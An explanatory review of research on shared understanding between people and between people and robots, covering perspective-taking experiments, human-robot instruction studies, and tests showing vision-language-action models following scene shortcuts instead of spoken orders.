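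*The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) describes a model that helps reconcile the two sets of results. In this model, listeners consider both views at the same time and give them roughly equal weight. Such a listener would use the speaker's view from the start but would still sometimes grab a hidden candle that fitted the words better.

Hawkins and colleagues wanted to explain why people don't give full weight to the other person's view. They argue that doing so takes effort, and that either person can save some if the other makes up for it. They calculated how much weight, from 0 to 1, each should give the other's view to best balance being understood against saving effort. With a moderate penalty for effort, the best weights were 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. The exact figures depend on the settings they chose, but the calculation shows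 that people can sensibly ignore part of what they know about each other's view.

If the work is shared like this, speakers should say more when they know that the listener can see things they can't. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with 83 pairs of people online. The speaker typed a message to get the listener to click on one object in a grid, and in half of the trials curtains hid two squares from the speaker. When the speaker could see only one star, "star" was enough to pick it out from the other visible objects. When there were curtains, speakers added 1.25 words on average, usually the star's texture and sometimes its colour, in case another star was behind them. Listeners chose the wrong object in only 2.5 percent of trials, but this is little evidence of whether the extra words helped, because the researchers never put an object of the same shape behind a curtain.

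This suggests another reason for the mistakes over the candle. Keysar's speaker followed a script, and someone speaking freely might have said more than "the small candle". When Hawkins and colleagues repeated a 2003 version of the task, they found that the scripted instructions were less informative than listeners would expect. Listeners made fewer mistakes as the game went on, apparently because they learned not to expect much help from this speaker. Some of the original errors may therefore have happened because listeners reasonably trusted the speaker to give them enough information.

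The speakers in this experiment could see the curtains, though. Raglan could not see the rising ground that hid the forts from Lucan, or at least did not see it as a curtain, so he had no reason to add "on the Causeway Heights". A commander will probably describe things more carefully if the robot's blind spots are obvious, but most robots don't come with a curtain over what they can't detect. (Researchers have since given AI models viewpoint tests of their own.)

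### Why closeness can make it worse

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) repeated the hidden-objects task in *The closeness-communication bias* and found that friends did worse than strangers. Each of 48 speakers directed a friend in one session and a stranger in another. Listeners moved the hidden object in 24 percent of trials with a friend and 15 percent with a stranger. They were about equally likely to glance at it with either, but were slower to correct themselves with a friend. Savitsky and colleagues think that people watch for differences with a stranger but do so less with a friend, because they assume a friend sees things as they do.

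The researchers also tested how well people understand friends and spouses whose words are ambiguous. Speakers tried to convey one of four meanings with a phrase such as "What have you been up to?", including irritation at someone's lateness and suspicion of an affair. Everyone faced away from each other, and listeners chose the meaning they thought the speaker intended. Guessing would have given 2.5 right answers out of 10. Among sixty students, friends did slightly better than strangers, although the difference could have been due to chance. Speakers in both this group and a group of 24 married couples overestimated their success more with the person they knew than with strangers.

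The couples had been married for 14.4 years on average, yet husbands and wives understood each other no better than strangers did. Speakers rated their confidence of being understood at 6.27 out of 10 with their spouse and 5.00 with strangers, but confidence was unrelated to how well they did. Only twelve sessions involved married couples, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for spouses. The task also gave them little chance to use what they knew about each other. It included nothing like a wife saying "the usual place" to her husband on the telephone, where she has a large advantage over a stranger.

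Still, the result fits Shattuck's study of army officers, whose decisions matched their commander's intent only 34 percent of the time on the strictest count. Those who had served together longest did not do clearly better. Two people share more as they spend time together, but their estimate of how much they share may grow even more.

Similarity can mislead people even when they are not friends. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, published in 2026, tested how well Italians could tell what someone speaking Spanish, or a variety of Chinese, was trying to convey. They overestimated their success more with Spanish. They had almost no clues to the meaning of the Chinese, and they recognized this. Spanish has many words that look or sound Italian, so it is easy to understand half of a sentence and feel that one has understood all of it. An owner may be in a similar position with a robot that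 speaks perfect English, whereas an obviously foreign machine would make the owner more cautious.

### Agreeing on a name

People in conversation can quickly agree on how to describe unfamiliar things. In a task that psychologists have used since the 1960s, one person repeatedly describes a set of odd shapes so that another, who can't see which shape is meant, can put them in the right order. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs ran the best-known version in 1986, with eight pairs of students and twelve shapes that looked vaguely like people. Speakers needed about 41 words per shape in the first round, but only about 8 by the sixth. For example, a shape first described as a person ice-skating with two arms out in front was later called "the ice skater".

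Nobody had decided beforehand what to call the shape, and another pair might have seen a ballerina. The two partners needed only to agree that, for now, the phrase meant this shape. Their general concepts of an ice skater could differ. If one had pictured a child on a pond and the other an Olympic champion, they would still have put the same card in the same place.

Speakers and listeners agree on names largely through the listener's responses. A listener can say "okay", ask which way the arms point or offer a different description, and the speaker can then shorten or change the name. In related experiments, people who only overheard such conversations did worse at arranging the shapes, even though they had heard every word. The partners had stopped talking once they understood each other, sometimes before the eavesdropper understood them. Similarly, an order that works well with one robot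 may not work with its replacement, which wasn't there when the owner and the first robot settled which glasses were "the good glasses".

Kabbach and Herbelot question whether people need similar concepts at all in order to communicate. According to what they call the socialization hypothesis, people in the same community end up with similar concepts because they grow up in similar surroundings and correct each other's use of words, as when an adult corrects a child who calls a sheep a dog. Researchers often assume that this similarity makes communication possible, but rarely say how similar the concepts must be.

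Kabbach and Herbelot built computer models from different collections of text to stand in for speakers with different experiences. Each model represents a word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. They then varied which dimensions of meaning the models used. Choosing dimensions that gave better similarity ratings for a list of word pairs did not reliably make two models' whole systems of meaning more alike. They could often make the systems more alike by using dimensions that did not correspond to each other. They conclude that communication is best seen as avoiding conflict, for which two people's concepts must be compatible but need not be the same.

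This is a good argument, but it is weaker as evidence about people, because their models never held a conversation or carried out an order. Suppose an owner counts vases as decoration and a robot counts them as clutter. If the family never leaves a vase on the table, the two can work together for years without trouble, and getting them to agree about vases would be wasted effort. The weakness is that compatibility depends on which situations come up. The difference stays hidden until somebody puts a vase on the table, just as the difference in how Wittgenstein's pupil understood the rule stayed hidden until he reached 1000.

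In most of the experiments where communication failed badly, people had no chance to discover the failure. Newton's listeners couldn't ask the tapper to hum, and Savitsky's speakers never learned which phrases their spouses had misunderstood. These results are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations fail, but a better guide to how often orders fail when the person giving them then leaves the room. The people describing shapes had feedback from the start and needed less of it over time. But feedback corrects only the differences that show up in what someone says or does. If a listener picks the wrong shape, the mistake is obvious within seconds, but if a robot recycles the bank letters, the family may not notice until they need one.

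## Laboratory experiments with people instructing robots

Keysar's listeners sometimes reached for the hidden candle even though they knew which compartments the speaker couldn't see into. People who give orders to a robot usually have to guess what it can detect. Researchers have tested how accurate these guesses are and what happens when they are wrong.

### What people think a robot can see

*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene from the team's earlier study. A robot is tidying the middle of a table while a person at the right-hand end watches a video. The person gets thirsty and asks, "Can you pass the cup?", meaning a cup at the left-hand end. The robot has not detected the cup because its camera covers less than 60 degrees, whereas human eyes cover more than 180. The paper reports that participants assumed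 the cup was in the robot's view and expected the robot to hand it over.

To measure how often people misjudge what a robot can see, Wang and colleagues had 41 people assemble a model aeroplane opposite Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall whose camera has a 54.4-degree field of view. The screws and screwdrivers lay on a table in front of Pepper. Participants asked Pepper for the item they needed if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would get it themselves. Without any help, they judged correctly 66 percent of the time and rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7.

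Pepper could always see two of the four objects, could never see one, and could see the other half the time. Someone who assumed that Pepper could see everything would have been right about 62.5 percent of the time, nearly as often as the participants were. This similarity doesn't prove that the participants made that assumption. Each person made only one guess without help, so their true rate of correct guesses could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent.

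Participants wore a headset that could add virtual objects to the room. When it put blocks on the table to mark the limits of Pepper's view, 95 percent guessed correctly. When it made Pepper's eyes look more deeply set, so that the sockets seemed to restrict its view, 85 percent did. With panels running from Pepper's head to the table, 81 percent did. The panels were meant to block off what Pepper couldn't see, but some people took them for beams lighting up what it could see. Confidence was about the same with every aid and without any, so it was a poor guide to whether people were right.

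Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, studied a harder judgement about what a robot believes after something has changed. People watched a video in which someone put a ball into one of two containers in front of Pepper. A curtain then closed in front of the robot, and an experimenter silently moved the ball to the other container. As Pepper was about to point to the ball, an eye-tracker recorded which of the robot's arms people looked at. Looking at the arm nearer the original container meant they expected Pepper not to know the ball had moved.

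With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 people expected Pepper not to know. With a transparent shower curtain, 6 of 10 expected it to know, which is about chance level. Each group had 30 people, but most didn't look at either arm in time. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people tend to assume an unfamiliar robot perceives the world as they do. The blackout result is consistent with this, but people who were thinking of an ordinary camera would have made the same prediction, because a camera can't see through a blackout curtain either. The shower curtain result suggests that many people weren't sure Pepper could see as well as a human.

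In another version, the containers made distinctive noises behind the blackout curtain. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight people who looked at an arm expected Pepper to work out from the sounds where the ball had gone, which would be a surprisingly generous assumption. But the paper is inconsistent about which side is which in this experiment, and by its own key the eight glances would mean the opposite.

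People did learn from watching. Some saw a robot that knew about the move despite the blackout curtain, and others saw one that didn't know despite the transparent curtain. Their predictions were correct 26 percent of the time on the first trial, 64 percent on the second, and around 70 percent after that, so most of the improvement came after a single demonstration. But this robot's behaviour showed directly what it could see, whereas someone watching the cleaning robot steer around the cat would learn the wrong lesson.

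Telling people about the robot's abilities may help less. Before each video, one group read a sentence about them, for example that the robot could see through things that people can't. This group predicted correctly 63 percent of the time, versus 44 percent for a group that read nothing. Thellman and Ziemke found no significant overall effect and suggest that such information may be of limited use. Their experiment was too small to settle whether it helps, since the results are compatible with anything from slight harm to an improvement of about 40 percentage points. The sentence clearly helped only for the blackout curtain.

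### Judging a robot by its body and origin

People who can't observe a robot for long have to judge what it knows from other clues. In two experiments reported in *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Lau and colleagues, 2005), participants estimated how much a robot knew based on what they knew themselves, where the robot came from and what language it spoke.

Where a person grew up and what language they speak are good clues to what they know. Someone who grew up in Hong Kong and speaks Cantonese can probably name the main streets there. Such signs of a shared community reveal much less about a robot, because one from a Hong Kong factory might have learned from the same data as one built in Ohio, and either could speak Cantonese after a change of settings.

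A robot's body may also mislead people about what it can sense. For *Bot Appétit!* (2025), researchers put people in a virtual kitchen with motionless robots of various shapes and asked them to imagine preparing food together. The exploratory study ends with the hypothesis that people infer what a robot can sense from what its body seems able to do. For example, they might assume that a robot with a hand can probably feel what it touches. That would be an easy mistake to make, since a robot's hand can be good at gripping a wine glass without having any sensor that detects how hard it is squeezing. The hypothesis still needs to be tested with working robots.

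*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), a review from October, reports that exposure to fictional robots also raises people's expectations of real ones. It describes two ways trust can fail to match a robot's abilities. Some people trust a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60 or 90 percent of the time. Others see that it grasps reliably and assume it will also hand things over safely, which is a different skill.

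According to the same review, first impressions depend heavily on appearance and novelty, and these effects fade over weeks. Most experiments in this field last an hour or less, so they mainly measure first impressions. Their results apply better to a hotel guest ordering from an unfamiliar robot than to a family that has owned one for a year.

### Ten requests for water

People also expect robots to understand polite requests. "Can you bring me water?" is literally a question about ability, but a customer who says it to a waiter is asking for water. Linguists call such a request an indirect speech act. Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, tested what happens when a robot takes such requests literally.

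About half of the 49 participants ordered three courses from a small wheeled robot in a pretend restaurant. The others told it to knock down three towers of cans. A researcher in a nearby room secretly controlled the robot. It carried out indirect requests for half of the people in each setting. For the rest, it replied to the literal meaning, so it answered "Could you bring me a salad?" by saying that it could, and "I'd like a salad" with the reply in the paper's title. For both groups, it obeyed direct commands such as "Bring me a salad" and even the single word "salad".

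One customer asked the robot for water ten times without getting any. When the customer asked "Can I have one water?", the robot replied that this was permissible. When the customer said "I'll take one water", it thanked the customer for an interesting prediction. The robot finally went to fetch the water when the customer said "My order is water". The customer then ordered cakes and noodles in the same stilted way, and never tried "Bring me".

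On average, 75 percent of what people said to the restaurant robot about their orders was indirect, compared with 16 percent for the demolition robot. People therefore seem to have followed restaurant manners rather than using one style for all robots. They typically needed six utterances to complete three orders with the literal robot and four with the other. Seven people, all from the groups with the literal robot, said they would be more direct next time. One explained that the robot got confused when "I talk like a normal casual person".

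Williams and colleagues suspect that a warning at the start might have prevented much of the trouble. They also admit that the task was so short that one or two indirect requests could account for the extra utterances. Participants still rated the literal robot 8 out of 10 for ease of interaction, compared with 10 for the other robot.

Polite formulas are no longer a serious obstacle. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) had already described software that could handle every indirect request in their experiments. IEEE Spectrum's *How Not to Order Water from a Robot Waiter* reports that Google's voice assistant, when asked whether it could count to ten, simply counted. Programmers can list the usual meanings of "can you" and "I'd like", and language models have learned them from text. Remarks are harder to interpret when their meaning depends on the time of day or what is on the table, because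 no list can settle what they mean.

### When "Got it" means very little

The literal robot's mistakes were obvious because the customer could tell that the water was missing. In *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (2014), Chai, She and colleagues studied mistakes that were much easier to overlook.

The researchers placed ten everyday objects between a person and NAO, a small humanoid robot. The person had a sheet with secret names for six of them, such as "Eric" for an orange bottle, and had to teach the robot which name belonged to which object. The person could easily recognise everything on the table, but the researchers made either a few of the objects (10 or 30 percent) or most of them (60 or 90 percent) unrecognisable to the robot. The robot could still detect something blue in a certain place, for example, without knowing that it was a can.

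They also varied how much the robot revealed. In some conversations, it gave brief replies like "Got it" or "I don't see it". In others, it described what it had detected, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric" or "I don't see it, but I see an orange bottle there". It pointed at objects in both cases. Each of the 24 participants had four conversations. Each conversation ended when the participant believed the robot had learned all six names, or when the robot had gone three minutes without learning anything.

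| Objects the robot couldn't recognise | Robot's replies | Conversations in which the person believed it had learned all six names | Average number it had really learned in those conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 30 percent | Brief | 17 of 24 | 3.5 |
| 10 or 30 percent | Descriptive | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |
| 60 or 90 percent | Brief | 14 of 24 | 2.4 |
| 60 or 90 percent | Descriptive | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |

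In the 31 conversations where brief replies satisfied the person, the robot had learned an average of only three names out of six. Its pointing did little to reveal the mistakes, because the table was crowded and the gesture could be imprecise. Captain Nolan's gesture towards the guns at Balaklava had the same weakness. The person could tell from "Got it" that the robot had matched the name to some object, but not which one.

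Chai and colleagues argue that the descriptions lowered people's belief in common ground because they exposed misunderstandings. That is plausible, but there may be another reason. The descriptions brought more objects into the conversation, which made it harder for the robot's software to work out what words like "it" referred to. When the robot could recognise few objects, the software got this right 74 percent of the time with brief replies and only about 60 percent with descriptions. Some of the conversations with descriptions may therefore have ended because the robot was stuck, not because the person had noticed a mistake.

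A follow-up experiment largely removed this problem. Participants repeated the 53 unfinished tasks while a researcher corrected the robot's interpretation of their words. In 28 of these, they ended up believing that the robot had learned every name. Where the robot could recognise few objects, it had learned 4.5 names on average if it gave descriptions and 3.25 if it gave brief replies. Where it could recognise most objects, descriptions did not help (4.4 names with descriptions and 4.75 with brief replies). Each average comes from a handful of conversations, but the results suggest that describing what it detects helps most when a robot's view of the table differs greatly from the person's. Even with descriptions and the researcher's help, people believed that the robot had learned names it had not.

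Robot vision has improved enormously since 2014, so a current robot would have little trouble with an orange bottle. Better recognition doesn't remove differences in viewpoint, though. In *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022) give the example of "the threats on the left", which could mean the left of an operator's screen or the left of a friendly aircraft. They rank two obstacles to common ground between military operators and machines as the most serious: differences in perception and how little the two share at the start. They based this ranking on professional experience and consultation, not an experiment, but the phrase would be just as ambiguous to a machine with perfect vision.

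### Whether a robot should say what it has understood

Describing everything takes time, and a robot that has understood correctly might do better to just act. In November, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) published the most direct test of this, *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their example, someone at a desk says, "It's dark in here." In the evening, this is a request to turn on the lamp, but early in the morning it is a request to open the curtains.

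The 32 participants worked with Tiago, a wheeled robot with an arm and a head. In one task they stocked shelves in a mock grocery shop. In the other they prepared an injection for a critically ill patient in a mock hospital laboratory, beside a timer counting down from ten minutes. Tiago could reach things that the participants couldn't. They could speak to it however they liked. A second robot also gave Tiago scripted indirect requests, so that every participant saw it deal with some requests of that kind.

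The researchers divided participants into four groups of eight. Tiago interpreted requests correctly for two groups and misread them in plausible ways for the other two, for instance by taking a "can you" request as a question about its abilities. In one group of each kind, Tiago asked questions before acting, such as whether a test tube should go in the centre of the table. In the other, it still spoke but acted without confirming what it had understood. Everyone did both tasks.

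People's sense of sharing an understanding with Tiago depended almost entirely on whether it interpreted them correctly. Their ratings were mostly near the top of the scale when it did and low when it didn't. Whether it confirmed its understanding made no reliable difference. This is worrying given Chai's results, because people seem to judge common ground by the outcome, and they have little to judge by when they can't see the outcome yet.

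Participants found it easiest to work with a robot that understood them and simply acted. They relaxed and began to speak more indirectly, as they would with a person. When Tiago acted on a wrong interpretation without asking, they had to notice the mistake, work out what had caused it and rephrase the request. One began to anticipate how Tiago might misread each sentence. Another first asked whether Tiago knew where the 30 grams of powder was, and requested the powder only after it had identified the right box. A third became resentful and said, "I don't want Tiago to be my colleague."

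Asking for confirmation also had a drawback. In the grocery task, people whose Tiago was always right grew impatient with its questions, and one wanted to "press a skip button". In the medical task, participants welcomed such questions, even from a robot that had always been right. One participant whose Tiago had been correct but asked nothing said it should have checked before mixing the test tube. Some also found that Tiago's questions helped them make vague requests clearer.

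The statistics on effort give weaker support than the interviews. In the researchers' model, confirming increased people's effort when Tiago was right and reduced it when Tiago was wrong, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.061). The researchers also report that confirmation felt slightly less burdensome at high stakes, but that estimate and three others in the model all have a standard error of 0.002, while the standard error for misinterpretation is 1.6. Data from 32 people cannot give estimates that precise, so the software probably failed to fit the model properly.

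Other features of the design limit what the results mean for a commander. The Tiago that asked questions also used precise descriptions, while the silent one repeated people's own words, so participants may have been reacting partly to the wording. Six of them said the difference in stakes didn't affect how they felt because they knew there was no patient. Zhang and colleagues measured how much effort communication seemed to take, not how many mistakes confirmation prevented. They also told Tiago's language model when to misinterpret, so the experiment can't show how often a robot would do so by itself.

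They recommend that a robot confirm its interpretation whenever the stakes are high, and that when the stakes are low and it is confident, it act without asking. Acting without asking is sensible then, as long as the robot's confidence is justified and someone is there to interrupt it. The robot that recycles the bank letters while its commander is upstairs meets neither condition.

A good household robot would probably be right nearly always but occasionally make a silent mistake, and no group worked with a robot like that. Participants with the unreliable Tiago soon learned to watch it, but an owner whose robot had cleared forty-nine tables correctly would have little reason to watch it clear the fiftieth.

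## Tests of robot control models and AI systems

A robot could clear many tables correctly without using the order "clear the table". If it only ever received that order in front of dirty plates, it could be responding to the plates alone. It would then clear the table even when told "bring me a chair", as long as dirty plates were there. Researchers can check for this by changing the order and leaving the table as it is, and several groups have done so since 2025.

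### How a robot learns to guess its task

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers usually build one. They start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, typically with a person steering. Each recording contains the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the commands it received and a label such as "clean up the kitchen". The network learns to predict the next short stretch of commands from the recent images and the label. Ai and colleagues' model predicts 50 steps at a time, or one second of movement on most of their robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model predicts again.

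Nothing in this training specifically rewards the network for using the label. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this causes trouble because people who record robot data usually set up a scene and repeat one task in it many times. Nearly every recording with a cabinet in view then has the label "open the cabinet", and nearly every one with a bottle has "pick up the bottle". The network can predict the right movements from the picture alone, so the label adds almost no information.

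Lian and colleagues trained a robot control model with the instructions left out. It succeeded 44.6 percent of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a similar model trained with instructions. Because the model without instructions did 93 percent as well, the second figure is a poor measure of how well a robot follows orders, though a reader who saw it alone would probably take it as one.

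Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a scene leaves for the order to settle. If a scene goes with only one task in training, the order adds 0 bits of information. If it goes with 16 equally common tasks, the order adds 4 bits, because 2⁴ is 16. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, averages only 0.88 bits. Nearly all of that comes from one of its four parts, called Goal, in which ten tasks share a scene. (Ten tasks give 3.32 bits, and a quarter of that is 0.83.)

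The results on LIBERO fit this calculation well. In the other three parts, Lian and colleagues' model without instructions succeeded between 86 and almost 100 percent of the time. On Goal it succeeded 9.8 percent of the time, about what it would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random, while the ordinary model succeeded 97.4 percent of the time. So these models can learn to use an order when training requires it. These results don't show whether they can follow an order that wasn't in the training.

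### A new order in a familiar scene

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings of meaningless letters. The simulated arm made nearly the same movements and went for the salad dressing. They show this by example and don't give a count. A person who couldn't make out an order might make the same guess if there was only one obvious thing to do, but two other examples are harder to explain that way. When they swapped the dressing for a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup, and when they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle had been.

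A sensible new instruction is a fairer test than gibberish. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 feasible new instructions for familiar LIBERO scenes and gave them to three models that had been trained on the original tasks. They also tested the models on the original tasks with the instruction removed.

| Model | Original tasks, with instruction | Original tasks, no instruction | New order: did the new task | New order: did the old task |
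|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last two are models from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, and π0.5 appears in most of the tests that follow. When given a new order, π0.5 was more than four times as likely to complete the old task as the new one. The familiar object was part of the problem. For one group of orders, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task involved, and average success across the three models doubled from 20 to 40 percent. This suggests that the models were able to do some of the tasks they failed when the old object was in view.

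*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested which parts of an order a model fails to follow. It kept the simulated scenes fixed and changed one element of the instruction at a time. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8 percent of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4 percent at the new ones. It succeeded 29.3 percent of the time when the order named a different object to pick up, but failed in all 260 attempts when the order named a different place to put the same object. If the original task was to put a bowl on a plate and the new order named the stove, a robot like this would still put the bowl on the plate. A commander who saw it pick up the correct bowl could reasonably think it had understood the order.

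The same thing happens with real robot arms. Fang and colleagues set out three identical white cups and trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one each with the left and right cups. When they asked for the left or right cup, the gripper touched the correct one only 20 or 30 percent of the time.

### When the word itself misleads the arm

These models can learn to use instructions. Guo and colleagues trained nine models on scenes in which as many as 16 tasks shared the same objects, so a model needed the instruction to tell which task to do. π0.5 learned to use it. Averaged over all the tests, it aimed for what the instruction called for 56 percent of the time, and only about 12 percent of the time when the instruction was blank. In the arrangements it had trained on, it understood instructions containing "left of", "right of" and "behind" 99.1 percent of the time. This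 fell to 45.5 percent when the researchers swapped the positions of the objects and kept the wording, because the model had come to treat the instruction as a label for a memorised movement.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models on a simulated coffee-making task with a red object and a blue object, one above the other. In training, orders containing the word "red" were paired with a downward movement. The test put the red object on top. GR00T-N1.6, a model from the chip company Nvidia, always chose correctly when the order said "top" or "bottom", but only 5 percent of the time when the order gave a colour, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. To score so far below chance, the model must have been using the colour word, and it had apparently learned that "red" meant "move down".

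Like Wittgenstein's pupil, the model had learned a rule that matched the intended one in every training example. Another model in the same study, Being-H0.5, scored 100 percent on "top" and 95 percent on "red" because it tended to grab whatever was on top.

In November, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that an order can override what the robot has detected. The paper compared six models on five LIBERO tasks, either moving the requested object or asking for a different one. Three models mostly took what the paper calls a scene shortcut, in which the arm ignored the order and went where it would have gone for the scene's original task. The other three, π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0, usually took an instruction shortcut. They responded to the new order but went to where the requested object had been during training, even if it had since been moved.

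In π0.5, the problem turned out not to be that the model couldn't find the butter. Zhang and colleagues examined its attention, the weights that set how much one part of a network draws on information from another. When they moved a wine bottle, the attention from the words "wine bottle" moved to the bottle's new position, but in such tests the arm mostly still went to the old position.

They then blocked two routes by which the instruction reaches the movements. One passes through the image, where the network matches the object's name to a spot in the picture. The other goes directly from the words to the movements. With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. It never did so with the image route blocked, but it did 64 times with the direct route blocked. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached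 the object in 199 of 200 attempts. In those scenes the two routes had always led to the same place, so nobody could have told from the robot's successes that one of them was wrong.

This finding means that it isn't enough for a commander to check what a robot detects. An owner could ask where the good glasses are, get the right answer, and still see the robot's arm go to the shelf where they were last week. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between answering and acting. The vision-language model inside π0.5 correctly answered 3 of 20 questions about one of their scenes, and another vision-language model answered 19. A robot model built on the better one still failed badly once they rearranged the objects.

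### Making the order count

The simplest remedy is to record more tasks in each scene, so that the model can no longer infer the task from the image alone. Even a few added demonstrations can help. In one of Fang and colleagues' experiments with a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts at four unfamiliar orders without demonstrations of them, and in 22 of 40 with two demonstrations of each.

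Hou and Zhao found that the benefit of training shrinks quickly as the number of new orders grows. Training on a single new order raised success on it from about 4 to 90 percent. Training on five new orders and one original task raised success on the new orders from 0 to 28 percent, but only to 4 percent when the training also included the other 39 original tasks. A family could probably teach a robot one exception this way, but teaching it to follow new orders in general is harder.

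Other researchers change how the model learns or acts, without new recordings. Lian and colleagues train a model on two versions of each example, and the part that controls movement can use the instruction in only one of them. They reward the model when its internal signals contain information about the instruction that can't be inferred from the picture alone. This raised success from 47.8 to 52.6 percent on the 24 tabletop tasks and from 55.2 to 66.5 percent on another simulated set. A real arm sorting vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, up from 71.

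Fang and colleagues leave the trained model alone and correct its movements as it acts. They calculate what it would do with the instruction and what it would do without, then exaggerate the difference:

movement = movement without order + ω × (movement with order − movement without order)

Suppose the arm would move 10 centimetres left, towards its usual target, without an order, but only 2 centimetres left with one. The order has shifted the movement 8 centimetres to the right. Multiplying this shift by an ω of 1.5, the value used for π0.5, makes it 12 centimetres, so the arm moves 2 centimetres right. Too large an ω makes the movements clumsy. The better version of this method raised π0.5's success on the new orders from 13.2 to 21.7 percent and cut its lapses into the old task from 60.9 to 36.2 percent. On a real arm, success rose by 17 percentage points on average.

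Both ideas did poorly when Guo and colleagues tested them on their own scenes. Lian and colleagues' training brought no real improvement. A method closely related to the exaggeration method cut π0.5's score on familiar arrangements from 93.6 to 55.9 percent, even at a mild setting. Guo and colleagues suggest that when a scene allows many tasks, the movement the model produces without an order is only a guess, so subtracting it adds noise.

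Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests another reason for caution, because exaggerating the effect of the whole instruction strengthens both the route through the image and the direct route that sends the arm to the old place. Their correction strengthens the image route and suppresses the direct one. With no further training, it raised π0.5's success in simulation from 16.6 to 40.8 percent when objects had moved, a big gain, although the arm still failed more often than not.

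Whether a robot control model ignores orders also depends on the vision-language model it is built on. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained various models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Some models ignored the order and did the task they had been trained on from that angle. SmolVLA, a small model, never did this, but it became prone to it when the researchers replaced its underlying vision-language model with others, including the one that scored best on general tests. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model with strong general ability will attend to orders.

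Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, called task scrubbing, adds a second small network during training to predict the task from the visual signals alone. The visual part of the robot model is trained to make this prediction harder, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task. They report that this often eliminated the shortcut, both in simulation and on real robots.

### The newest commercial models

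Nearly all the failures so far come from simulated tabletop tests and from research models fine-tuned on a few dozen tasks. That narrow fine-tuning probably causes much of the problem. A company that trains its model on many homes and tasks gives it fewer chances to guess the command from the scene.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, supports this. Its training data included many kinds of robots, videos of people and failed attempts, with labels for how well and how fast each attempt went. Ai and colleagues tested it on real robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. They report that it followed a high proportion of the instructions and did much better than π0.5. It also did better on indirect requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup".

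The researchers also gave π0.7 orders that contradicted patterns in its training data. The data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers asked for the reverse. Earlier models struggled with this, but π0.7 could do it. Another order was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when every recording of the task showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 succeeded only with help from a second model, which drew a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. With a picture of food going into the fridge, a model is much less likely to repeat the movement it was trained on than with words alone.

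The company ran these tests on its own product, and none of the independent studies above included π0.7. Ai and colleagues report that the model often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on familiar tasks, but 60 to 80 percent on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. They also acknowledge that with so much training data, it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new.

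It is also odd to count it as a success when a robot obeys an order to throw the dishes in the bin. This shows that the order determines the action, which is what the researchers were testing. But a commander who says this has usually misspoken, and a helper who understood the order's purpose would check first. As robots get better at following orders literally, slips of the tongue will do more harm.

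Google DeepMind released a newer model on 10 November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. A dexterous robot could still fail to follow orders, for example by folding a napkin well when someone asked it to fetch one.

Other researchers skip the specialised robot model and let a general AI agent control the robot directly. *AgentRoboCritic* (November 2026), which evaluates such agents action by action, calls this a promising route to general-purpose robots but finds that physical execution still holds them back. If execution remains the limit, the main weakness may shift from understanding orders to carrying them out, where a commander can at least see the failures.

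### Whose left?

Even a robot that takes account of every word in "the threats on the left" has to work out whose left the commander means. If the commander means their own left, a robot that uses its own will always be right when the two stand side by side, and always wrong when they face each other across a table. When they are at right angles, one's left and right are the other's near and far. A commander who usually stands behind the robot could go for months without learning whose point of view it uses.

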